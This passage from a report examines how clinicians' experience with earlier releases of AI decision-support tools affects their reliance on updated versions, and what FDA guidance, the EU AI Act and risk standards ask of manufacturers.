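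There is even less evidence for training. Like the earlier ChatGPT trial, the trial of coloured warnings recruited only trained physicians, so neither trial can show whether training helps. The physicians in the coloured-warnings trial had at least 10 hours of training on language models, and the warnings still improved their scores, so training evidently does not make other safeguards unnecessary.

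Requiring clinicians to justify their decisions is another form of cognitive forcing. Everett's participants had to list evidence for and against each diagnosis they proposed, but again the rule applied to everyone. To measure its effect, researchers would have to let some participants skip the list. Requiring a justification could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by making clinicians compare the advice with the facts of the case. It could also make them more likely to reject good advice that is hard to defend in writing, such as a cancer warning based on a pattern no radiologist can see. Writing reasons also takes time, so a hospital might reserve the requirement for high-risk decisions.

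### Measures for a change of release

The clinicians in these trials did not learn one release and then switch to another, so the results cannot show which measures correct for the effects of experience with an older version. Jabbour and colleagues came closest by asking participants whether they had used decision-support tools before, and the 78 who had used them seemed to cope better.

| Compared with cases done without AI | Had used decision support | Had not |
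|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy when wrong scores were visible | 9 points | 12 points |
| Rise in needed treatments not given when the tool withheld scores | 2 points | 13 points |

Experience may have taught these clinicians what they can infer when a tool gives no alert. But they were also more likely to be older, male, and physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, and the participants' experience was with other products, whose quality nobody recorded.

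Some of the measures could cause new problems when a product changes. If a hospital's old sepsis alert stayed silent when a patient's risk was low, and the new version also stays silent when its prediction is uncertain, a nurse who still takes silence to mean low risk will miss patients. A display of results on similar cases could also mislead clinicians if it includes the old release's results, because they would then judge the new release partly by the old one's performance. If the display starts again from zero, it will have nothing to show on the first day unless the manufacturer or hospital has already run the new release on stored cases.

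Measures that depend on clinicians reading the advice, such as a coloured light or a careful explanation, also do little for those who have stopped reading it. A nurse who closes every alert unread because the last version was usually wrong needs some way to see the new version's results without first trusting it.

A side-by-side comparison of the two releases would show users what had changed. Solomon's online participants were much better at rejecting harmful updates when they watched both versions in the situations where their results differed most. The obvious cases to show clinicians are those in which the advice changed. In the earlier example of backward compatibility, the new release corrected 16 errors and made 8 new ones, so a radiologist could learn about the changes from 24 cases instead of 100.

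She would also need to know how those cases were chosen. The new release is wrong in a third of them but in only 12% of all cases, so someone who saw the comparison without the overall figure could trust the software too little. The 8 new errors would be most useful to a radiologist who had relied on the old version, and the 16 corrections to one who had ignored it.

A trial period with feedback would let clinicians quickly gain experience with a new release. They would respond to its advice on stored cases and learn the outcome of each case immediately. The nurse in the simple Bayesian model needed to see 176 new alerts, and on a ward she might never follow up that many. At 30 seconds each, she could review 176 stored cases in about an hour and a half, and the doctor could review the 92 needed in 46 minutes. The stored cases would have to contain the usual mix of right and wrong advice,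 or both would misjudge the release's accuracy.

Feedback may not work this well. It did not make trust match reliability among the online workers in Holland and Neyedli's study, or stop the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study from accepting wrong advice. Feedback may work better if it shows clinicians what the errors have in common, such as poor results after surgery, instead of only counting them.

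Retraining clinicians at each release could explain such patterns to them directly. Within weeks, Penda's coaching changed how clinicians responded to alerts, although they did not have to unlearn an earlier version. The coaching also took managers and respected colleagues a lot of work, and hospitals could hardly repeat it for each update to a product like OpenEvidence, which introduced three new models in one month. They would have to save it for updates that change what a clinician should do, such as a new alert threshold or the extension of a tool to children, and would depend on the manufacturer to identify those updates.

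## What regulators and standards ask of manufacturers

Hospitals can prepare staff for an update only if they know what the manufacturer changed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices tell users about such changes. Neither its guidance on updates nor the law behind that guidance requires manufacturers to study how users of the old version respond to the new one.

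Manufacturers must obey statutes and regulations, but they may depart from FDA guidance if they meet the legal requirements another way. The word "should" in FDA guidance indicates a recommendation.

### Automation bias in US guidance on decision support

A US law of 2016 excludes some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the FDA's device requirements. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must support a health professional's decision with recommendations, and it must be intended to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

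Mammography software analyses images, so it always counts as a device. Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can be excluded from the definition of a device. Doctors override most alerts of this kind, and hospitals may be using them without any FDA review.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA cited automation bias when interpreting the recommendation criterion. It warned that the bias may occur when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options (Foley, *Developers Take Note*). Software for time-critical decisions also failed this criterion (C&M Health Law, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January. The current version is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces.

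| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Part of the recommendation criterion | Part of the independent-review criterion |
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails the recommendation criterion | Software fails the independent-review criterion |
| A single recommendation | Software had to offer more than one option | Acceptable if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |

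JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes removing automation bias and urgency from the recommendation criterion as loosening the rules. But software has to meet every criterion to avoid being classed as a device, so a tool for urgent decisions still counts as one. FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert that calls for treatment within hours would probably be a device too.

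FDA has loosened its policy on single recommendations, but National Law Review points out that the agency does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with one 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but experiments have since found the bias among clinicians. FDA's more specific claim, that urgency increases the bias, has weaker support. In Rosbach's experiment, a time limit made pathologists' errors larger but not more frequent.

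FDA defines automation bias to include both commission and omission errors, but its explanation of the independent-review criterion does not cover clinicians who reject good advice.

To meet that criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and identify any patient groups for whom its accuracy is untested or varies widely. It also recommends showing what is unknown about the individual patient, such as missing data. In some cases, developers "may need to perform usability testing". Such a test could show that clinicians are able to check the advice, but not that they still check it after a year of good results, and trials of explanations give little reason to assume they do.

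The legal criterion also depends on what the manufacturer intends. A doctor might stop reviewing the basis for a tool's recommendations because the previous release was nearly always right. As the law is worded, her habit alone would not make the software a device.

### Changes that FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which FDA approves specified future changes along with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

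Once FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from the plan, so a recommendation can become binding in practice once the manufacturer writes it into the plan. For example, a manufacturer that promises in its plan to train users at each update risks legal action if it skips the training.

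In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer retrains the model to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer may release the update if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original figure. It also updates the labelling and informs users. The example includes no test of how nurses respond.

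Suppose the old release raised 1,000 alarms in a month, 100 of them correct, and the new one raises 550, again with 100 correct. The update would remove 450 false alarms and meet the manufacturer's target. But a nurse who had learned to respond to only 60% of correct alarms would still miss 40 if she kept that habit, so the update would not help those 40 patients.

The agreed margin could also matter to a nurse who assumes there is no emergency when the monitor is silent. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 93%, the monitor would miss 7 in every 100 emergencies instead of 5. That might be acceptable in exchange for far fewer false alarms, but she would need to know about it.

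FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each modified version with both the original and the version before it. The comparison with the previous version is useful because users remember that version better than the one FDA first authorized. FDA does not ask for a measure of backward compatibility, although a manufacturer that ran both versions on the same test cases could calculate it with almost no extra work.

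### What users learn about an update

FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, they should revise the labelling to describe the change and the device's current performance. They may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

In an appendix, FDA lists further questions for manufacturers to consider:

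- How will users see which version produced an output?
- Can users read the new labelling before the update, or opt out of it?
- Will the manufacturer rerun stored patient data on the new model and report clinically meaningful differences?
- Is there a plan for returning to the previous version if necessary?

Rerunning stored data most resembles the side-by-side demonstrations that helped Solomon's participants reject harmful updates. But FDA presents these as questions that may not apply to every product, so a manufacturer could answer "no" to the third and still receive authorization.

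These recommendations would remove some of the causes of update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe. A version history would record the changes, but a doctor in acute care may have no time to open it. Showing the version beside each output would alert her to a change, although she could not tell from the version number alone which patients the change affects.

The 2022 law is narrower than the guidance. It lets FDA require labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. A nurse who ignores alarms because most used to be false also needs to know when the device has improved. FDA could require the labelling to include that information if it considered this necessary for safe use, but the law does not oblige FDA to do so.

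### Draft guidance and generative AI

FDA also has broader draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It was still a draft in October 2026, and FDA made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). The agency says on its page for the paper that the document is not guidance and does not change policy.

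The FDA's discussion paper proposes ten kinds of benchmark test, one of which covers communication and includes automation bias, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Because these tests take place outside clinical care, they might show whether the software's wording encourages people to accept its advice too readily, but not whether doctors who have used it for months still check its advice.

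FDA also asks how manufacturers should handle changes that come from the supplier of the underlying language model. The model behind AI Consult in Kenya, for example, apparently changed between two studies. Under the proposals, a manufacturer could repeat the original benchmark tests after a change.

Another idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to manufacturers, has long argued for this. Such monitoring could in principle reveal the effects of experience, because experienced users exist only after a product goes on sale. But the methods under discussion are repeated benchmarks, checks for drift in performance, and independent clinicians' reviews of sampled inputs and outputs. To detect changes in reliance, a manufacturer would also have to record whether users followed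 the software's advice.

### European law, British projects and risk standards

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to address automation bias. They must enable the people who oversee these systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, and to disregard or override it. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, manufacturers of medical devices do not yet have to comply.

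Making users aware of automation bias may not be enough, since a warning did little to protect the students in Lyell's study from faulty alerts. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers over-reliance but not the rejection of good advice or users' experience with an earlier release.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been testing regulatory approaches to AI devices with manufacturers through a programme called AI Airlock. In 2026 it also held a workshop on change plans and on monitoring products after sale. This work can shape later rules but does not bind manufacturers.

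Risk-management standards offer a more practical way to deal with users' past experience. ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for medical devices, sets out how manufacturers identify hazards, reduce the risks and check whether their measures work. For AI devices, FDA refers manufacturers to a 2022 report on applying ISO 14971 by the US standards body AAMI. AAMI's 2023 guidance, TIR34971, treats overtrust as a hazard. A manufacturer could therefore list good experience with the old release as a possible cause of overtrust in the new one, and a history of false alarms as a possible cause of missed treatment.

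A newer international document, ISO/TS 24971-2, also covers risk management for machine learning but excludes large language models. Manufacturers therefore cannot rely on it for guidance on tools like AI Consult, where an unnoticed change of model is a particular risk.

### Must manufacturers study experienced users?

Several passages in FDA's guidance on change plans come close to asking for such a study.

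| What FDA recommends or asks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A description of "how legacy users will be affected by the software update" | Who counts as a legacy user, and whether the manufacturer must test anything |
| Whether users need to interact with the device during testing | Whether these should be new or experienced users |
| How to address "clinical usability" for a change | Whether usability includes over-reliance and under-reliance |
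| A plan for communicating with users or training them | Whether the manufacturer must check that their behaviour changed |
| How to track harm and misdiagnosis after each update | How to count correct advice that users ignored |

The passage on legacy users comes closest, but FDA does not define "legacy users." They could be people who learned to work with the old release, or hospitals that still run it on old equipment. A manufacturer might satisfy the recommendation by explaining that the update works with older scanners.

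A usability test could miss the problem if the manufacturer recruits only newcomers. Suppose newcomers respond to 90% of the new release's correct alarms, and nurses who remember the old release respond to 60%. In a hospital where four in five nurses remember it, the overall rate would be 66%, far below the 90% measured in the test.

Tracking harm after an update may not reveal under-reliance. If a nurse dismisses a correct alarm and the patient deteriorates, the device has worked as designed, so the hospital may not report it as a device problem.

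Requiring a study of experienced users for every update would be expensive and could delay improvements that make patients safer. It would make more sense to require one for updates that change what clinicians should do. FDA already has some ability to ask for this, because it can request additional information about a plan for particular types of device. Manufacturers could also include such a study in their plans voluntarily. If FDA authorized the plan, the manufacturer would have to run the study before releasing the update.
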